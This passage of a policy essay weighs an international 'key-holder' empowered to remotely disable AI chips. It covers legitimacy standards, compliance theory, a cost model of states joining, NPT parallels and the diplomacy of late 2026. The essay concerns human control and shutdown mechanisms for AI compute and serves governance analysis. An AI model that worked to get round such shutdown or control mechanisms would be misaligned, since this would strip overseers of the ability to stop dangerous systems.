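There is little evidence that direct power matters apart from the stakes. The Security Council isn't a key-holder, since states still have to carry out its sanctions, and the aid studies don't compare it with a body that only reports. The IAEA's Board would make a good comparison because 22 of its members serve two-year terms, as the Council's elected members do. If their aid rose before the votes on Iran as much as Council members' aid rises in busy years, direct power would look much less important than it does in the model. If their aid hardly changed, that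 would support the model.

Even then, more pressure wouldn't necessarily make capture more likely. The internet's root key is an obvious target, yet its guards have kept it safe since 2010. However, they have never had to decide whether to switch off a government's computers.

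## What legitimacy the power to disable requires, and whether states would accept it

Even an independent key-holder would need a right to stop other people's computers, and enough governments would have to accept its locks for that power to matter. These two requirements conflict. The surest way to get locked chips into most countries is to sell no other kind, but when a government has no alternative, its acceptance counts for little as consent.

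### A standard for bodies that cannot use force

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a way to judge the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the IMF and the Security Council. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which gives people a reason to comply even with rules they think unwise. A club member has this kind of reason after agreeing to the club's rules. An institution can be legitimate without being perfectly just.

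They reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. State consent is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on to an institution, and requiring every state to consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies is better, but a weak democracy can hardly refuse to join a body like the WTO when staying out would cost it dearly. World democracy would need a world public that debates common problems, and none exists.

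Their own standard combines several presumptive tests. Democratic states should keep giving their consent, perhaps by reaffirming the founding treaty from time to time. The institution should not persist in violating basic human rights, and no feasible alternative should offer much greater benefits. The institution should also follow its own procedures, pursue its stated goals, give public reasons for its important decisions, and let outsiders check its work and challenge its terms. An institution that fails one of these tests may still be legitimate if its benefits are large and the alternatives are bad.

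The IAEA does fairly well by this standard. Its members agreed to inspections, and they can read its findings before deciding what to do. Its weakest point is probably procedure, because the Board delayed a report on Iran for 15 months even though the Statute required the report.

A key-holder would have a harder time establishing its legitimacy. Philosophers usually hold states to a stricter test, because states claim that people must obey them and that they may use force. Buchanan and Keohane think that test is too strict for global institutions, which "generally do not wield coercive power". A key-holder could not fully rely on that argument. Switching off a chip isn't violence, but unlike cancelling a licence, it physically prevents a company from defying the decision and arguing about it later.

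Governments' ability to defy an institution is also a check on it. If they stopped believing in the IAEA's legitimacy, they would shut out its inspectors, and the agency would soon have little information. A key-holder could keep disabling chips long after everyone had stopped believing it had the right to. It would need people's belief mainly when governments decide whether to install the locks, and later whenever owners consider replacing locked chips with unlocked ones.

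Comparative benefit may be the hardest test for a key-holder to pass. The power to disable chips is hard to justify if verification alone would work nearly as well, and Aarne and Petrie's model suggests that verification alone might even be more stable.

### More power, more demand for reasons

Most international bodies make requests, and states follow them because they accept that the body knows its subject. Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, compares this kind of authority to that of a fitness instructor, who can direct a chief executive's workout but nothing else. A few bodies, such as the Security Council, have a recognised right to impose sanctions but rely on powerful states to enforce them. A key-holder would have the limited authority of an expert body, but it could also coerce states directly by disabling their chips.

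Rauh and Zürn (2019), in *Authority, politicization, and alternative justifications*, argue that the more authority an international body gains, the more likely the public is to contest it. A body that mostly coordinates willing governments can justify itself by its expertise and results. Once it restricts choices that matter to ordinary people, they begin to ask whether its decisions are fair and who took part in making them. Campaign groups take these complaints to officials, who can change how they work and explain themselves. Officials can also wait for the protests to fade and return to talking about expertise, but this causes more trouble later.

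They tested this on the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and the North American Free Trade Agreement from 1992 to 2012, using measures of each body's authority, counts of protests and 128,853 newspaper articles. The patterns fitted the argument, but the demands for fairness and participation did not last in the elite newspapers. Four economic bodies are a small sample, and protests against trade rules may have causes unrelated to authority. Still, a body able to halt a country's data centres would probably attract at least as much controversy as the World Bank.

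Public dispute over a key-holder's legitimacy might also arise suddenly. The key-holder might do nothing visible for ten years, and most people would first hear of it when a shutdown stopped their bank's systems. By then, "Our experts thought it was dangerous" would be a poor answer. The body would have to make its case, and let people dispute it, long before it disabled anything.

Zürn adds that institutions lose legitimacy when they apply their rules unevenly. This favours an all-or-nothing lock, because its operator cannot exempt allies. Anyone running a targeted switch would have to explain why they had stopped one company and not another, and the side that was stopped would seldom believe the explanation.

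### What owners and governments could fairly demand

The safeguards that suit an inspectorate would be too weak for a key-holder. The right-hand column is a proposal, and no existing body meets all of it.

| | Body that only reports | Key-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The inspected state signs an agreement | States that host chips sign, and reaffirm every few years |
| Reasons | Members see the evidence before anyone acts | Holders publish their reasons within days of acting |
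| Appeal | The accused state argues before the Board and the Council | An independent panel hears the owner within about a day |
| Compensation | Seldom needed, since a report stops nothing | A fund pays owners who broke no rule |
| Voice for states with few chips | Elected seats on the Board | Seats on the fact-finding body and the appeals panel |

Buchanan and Keohane give weight only to the consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. By that standard, China's consent would add nothing to a key-holder's legitimacy, yet a scheme without China would have little point. If governments must regularly vote to reaffirm their consent, somebody also has to decide in advance what happens to the chips if a vote fails. Unlocking them would let any government that can block the vote end the scheme, while keeping them locked would leave the key-holder controlling people whose governments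 have withdrawn their consent.

To be legitimate, a key-holder would have to give reasons for disabling chips. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which leads buyers to assume the worst. The key-holder's evidence would often be secret, because it came from spies or described a dangerous technique that others might copy. The key-holder could show this evidence immediately to reviewers from rival states and later publish what was safe to release. That wouldn't satisfy everyone, but a finding endorsed by both American and Chinese reviewers would be hard to dismiss as a plot by either country.

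An appeal panel that ruled quickly enough for a data centre would make more mistakes than the court that hears Euratom cases, so it should be able to reopen its own decisions.

Governments that slaughter healthy cattle to contain an epidemic often pay the farmers, partly so that farmers will report sick animals. Compensating owners whose chips were wrongly stopped would likewise give owners less reason to hide chips or break the locks. A compensation fund should pay any owner who followed the rules, even if the key-holder acted reasonably on the evidence it had. This would work for a targeted shutdown, because many contributors could compensate one victim. In a global shutdown, nearly all the contributors would also be claimants, and the countries with the most chips would largely be paying themselves.

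The World Bank has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors, as Buchanan and Keohane point out. A key-holder accountable only to countries with many chips would repeat that mistake. A country with hardly any chips may still run its hospitals on foreign AI, and an AI disaster could hurt it as much as any other country. But giving such a country a key would revive the worries about bought votes and threats that are easy to make. Letting it help establish the facts and judge appeals seems a reasonable compromise, although poorer governments would certainly point out that this is less than equal power.

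### Do strict agreements need enforcement?

Governments would also ask whether they needed a kill switch at all. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states mostly keep their agreements without much threat of punishment. Officials follow an existing rule because reconsidering it takes time and effort. Governments help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms usually suit them, and they feel some obligation to keep their word. In their view, many breaches are not deliberate, and sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also suggested that if violations are common, the treaty probably did not suit the states bound by it.

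Chayes and Chayes admitted that statistics cannot prove the general claim. They asked how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose treaties that are easy to keep, so a good record of compliance may only show that they avoid difficult promises. Their example is a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends concerts in two districts and finds that the orchestra with far fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than the other. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

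They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment must be to deter it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If either cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a while. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even the threat of ending the agreement permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

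Much of the history they review fits their argument. The SALT II treaty of 1979 let the superpowers' nuclear stocks grow by 50 to 70%. The START treaty of 1991 counts against their argument, because it made real cuts without provisions for enforcement. But they doubt the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

The closest parallel to a chip lock is the requirement that oil tankers have separate ballast tanks. For more than 20 years governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and 30 times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks instead, so that ships no longer filled their oil tanks with seawater. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and a port could detain a ship without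 the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Supporters of the managerial approach credit the visibility of the tanks, while Downs and colleagues say that visibility would have achieved little without the detentions. Visibility and detention were probably both necessary. The equipment rule was also much easier to check than the discharge limit, which is the best argument for building limits on AI into the hardware.

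Limits on frontier AI as strict as those in the MIRI draft would be very deep, and they would need enforcement from the start because punishing a cheat afterwards, as in the tariff example, might come too late to matter. On this point Downs and colleagues seem closer to the truth than Chayes and Chayes. But Chayes and Chayes's account better fits honest mistakes, such as the boxes of uranium that Advanced Nuclear Fuels shipped to America, and a lock stops a data centre over an ambiguous breach before anyone has discussed it.

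The need for enforcement also affects how many states should join. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states might agree on stricter terms and enforce them better, though they do not know whether strictness and wide membership conflict. In the Mediterranean, governments won broad agreement on pollution by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution rose.

Selling only locked chips would partly avoid this conflict for AI, since the states that control the supply could agree on strict terms among themselves and still bring in everyone who needed their chips.

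### A state decides whether to join

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country with a large AI industry thinks that without an agreement there is a 5% chance each year that a rival's uncontrolled project will do it $2 trillion of damage. Its expected loss is $100 billion a year. An agreement based on verification alone would cut the chance to 2%, and one backed by a key-holder would cut it to 1%. Either would cost the country $50 billion a year in AI projects it had to give up. The key-holder might also stop the country's chips by mistake, with probability p each year and a loss of L each time.

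| Arrangement | Expected damage from rivals | Projects given up | Wrongful shutdowns | Total, billions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $100 billion | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| Verification only | $40 billion | $50 billion | 0 | $90 |
| Key-holder | $20 billion | $50 billion | p × L | $70 + p × L |

The country should prefer the key-holder to having no agreement if p × L is below $30 billion. That comparison flatters the key-holder, though, because verification alone is also on offer. To beat verification, p × L has to be below $20 billion, so the break-even point is

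p = $20 billion / L.

If a wrongful shutdown lasts a week and costs $100 billion, the country can tolerate at most a 20% chance of one each year. Under Buterin's rule that all three bodies must sign, the chance in the earlier example was 5.9%, so the country would accept the key-holder. If the shutdown lasts three months and costs $1.3 trillion, the country can tolerate at most a 1.5% chance, so it should refuse. At 5.9%, it should accept only if a wrongful shutdown would last less than about three and a half weeks. The speed with which a mistake can be reversed therefore matters as much as how often mistakes happen.

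A deliberate attack changes the result more than any accident. Suppose the country fears that a rival will gain control of the key during a military crisis, which would cost it $5 trillion. The break-even probability is then 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years. The IAEA is not yet 70, and no international organisation has existed long enough to demonstrate such reliability, so a government might reasonably refuse even a key-holder with an excellent record.

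A country with no AI industry would give up almost nothing by joining an agreement, and a shutdown would harm it much less than it would harm a leading AI power. Such a country has good reason to want an agreement, and this difference may help explain why so many of the leading AI powers were missing from the 21-country statement in September 2026. But its signature also matters less to other countries, because it has few chips to restrict.

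### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty differs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty won nearly universal membership partly because it placed the lightest obligations on the most powerful states. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Only the other members must place their nuclear material under safeguards. After West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained about unequal treatment, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to inspectors. All five powers later made voluntary arrangements for inspections, but they decide which plants to offer.

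An agreement on a chip switch could not copy this exemption. The treaty aims to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so it achieves a good deal even if the five keep theirs. The danger from frontier AI comes mostly from the countries that already lead, so an agreement that exempted the United States and China would not restrain the governments most likely to build a dangerous system.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for most of its members, because those states were not trying to build a bomb anyway. Their good record is weak evidence of how states would behave under limits that went against their interests. The promise not to build a bomb was much harder for Iraq, North Korea and Iran to keep, and those are the cases where safeguards ran into trouble. South Africa is an important exception, since it dismantled six bombs before it joined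 in 1991.

The two systems also differ in what a state keeps when it leaves. A member of the treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It keeps its reactors, its scientists and whatever they have learned. Suppliers may ask for equipment back, but the IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. If a state left a signature system, its chips might stop working within a week, unless it had broken the locks or built its own chips.

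The power to disable a state's chips makes its promise more believable to rivals and more frightening to the state itself. Governments often sign treaties because they know they can leave if things go badly. A long notice period would reassure them, but a departing state that received the signatures its chips need for another year could use that time to train whatever it liked. It would be better to let its chips fall back on permanent basic permissions, like those in the flexHEG baseline ruleset, if engineers can build them.

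### How a key could bring states in

A government willing to limit its own AI projects may still refuse an agreement because it expects others to cheat. This worry is greatest in countries where courts, journalists and whistleblowers would expose any violation. Such a country would have to keep the rules, so it would be foolish to accept them if its rivals faced no such scrutiny. A lock that worked the same way in every country's chips would remove this disadvantage.

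Suppose, in the example above, that verification is poor and only reduces the yearly chance of disaster from 5% to 4%. Verification alone then costs the country $130 billion a year, more than the $100 billion it loses with no agreement, so it stays out. If a key-holder could still reduce the chance to 1%, and wrongful shutdowns lasted a week, the total would be about $76 billion and the country would join, so the agreement would depend on the lock. Even Chayes and Chayes accept part of this reasoning, noting that essential parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply.

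But if inspectors miss most violations, a key-holder that relies on them won't know when to stop the chips. The argument works much better for rules that chips apply automatically than for a council that decides case by case. It also depends on rivals having no large stock of older chips and no way to bypass the lock. So governments may well accept an agreement because it includes a key, provided they already trust the hardware and the count of chips, and that trust requires verification.

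### Separating the facts from the shutdown

One compromise would have different bodies investigate suspected violations and shut down chips. A technical agency would investigate and publish its findings, and a key-holder could disable chips only after the agency had found a violation. Anyone who wanted to disable a rival's chips would then have to corrupt both bodies. The chips' owner would also learn of the accusation before the shutdown, except in an emergency.

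Suppose each body has the error rates used earlier, a 2% yearly chance of wrongly supporting a stop and a 20% chance of failing to support one in an emergency. If both must agree and they err independently, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.04%, but the chance of failing to act rises to 36%. Their errors would not be independent, though, because the key-holder would be reading the agency's reports. If the key-holder believed whatever the agency told it, the chance of a wrongful stop would rise back towards 2%.

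The separation also resembles the arrangement between the IAEA and the Security Council, under which action on Iran has been slow. A deadline for acting on findings would help. The WTO offers a bolder solution, which Downs and colleagues praised. Under the older trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under an AI agreement, a finding could similarly lead to a shutdown unless a large majority of the key-holder's council voted against it.

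The United States accepted automatic enforcement of trade rules at the WTO but later disabled it. It disliked the rulings of the WTO's appeals body and refused to approve new judges, so from December 2019 the body could no longer hear cases. A losing government could then block a ruling by filing an appeal that no one could hear. The United States would have much stronger reasons to disable a system that could switch off American data centres.

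### Verification first

Governments could instead begin with inspections and chip registers and add enforcement later. This is cheaper, and most of the tools are closer to being ready. After several years of inspections, governments could also count the false alarms and estimate how often a key-holder would have disabled an innocent owner's chips, which is what matters most in deciding whether to join.

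The two schools of thought about compliance come fairly close to agreeing on how cooperation can start. Chayes and Chayes think that a loose agreement may lead to more serious cooperation. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation can begin with little enforcement, but doubt that it can go much further without stronger enforcement. The usual model of gradual progress is the protection of the ozone layer. The first international conference met in 1977, and governments adopted a general convention in 1985, agreed on specific limits in 1987 and tightened them in 1990. That process took 13 years, and governments may not have that long to agree on AI policy.

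Delay would also favour states that wanted to avoid enforcement altogether. Each year of verification without enforcement would add unlocked chips to the world's stock, and the leading countries would have more to lose by accepting locks. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on a date or event that would trigger enforcement, as they did with snapback.

They could also fit new chips with a dormant lock that worked only after all the founding states had signed an activation order. The hardware would then already be in place when the states agreed to use it. But buyers would have to believe that the lock was really dormant, and after the dispute over Nvidia's H20, China would want to inspect it closely. An openly documented lock, with parts from both sides, might pass that inspection.

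An arrangement that starts with verification and moves to enforcement only after an agreed trigger has the best chance of attracting both the United States and China. Even then, each would probably insist on being able to block a shutdown of its own chips, as the MIRI draft allows.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 governments had agreed on very little of this, although several had adopted the phrase "human control". On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes,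 2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

Most of that is verification. The principle could support a kill switch, since switching a system off is one of the plainest forms of human control, but it doesn't specify which humans should control the switch. Britain's government had rejected a national kill switch in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham also presented Britain that month as an honest broker between the powers. A vague principle suits that role because nobody has to refuse it.

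Governments had a technical reason to hurry. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after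 the talks. The most concrete step followed an earlier summit in September. According to Axios, the United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel lets one government warn the other but gives neither a right to inspect anything.

On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. An international key-holder would be among the strongest forms of regulation. The American position could change, since Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September but was speaking of guardrails by November. As of November, though, the United States, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, opposed much milder measures than a lock on them.
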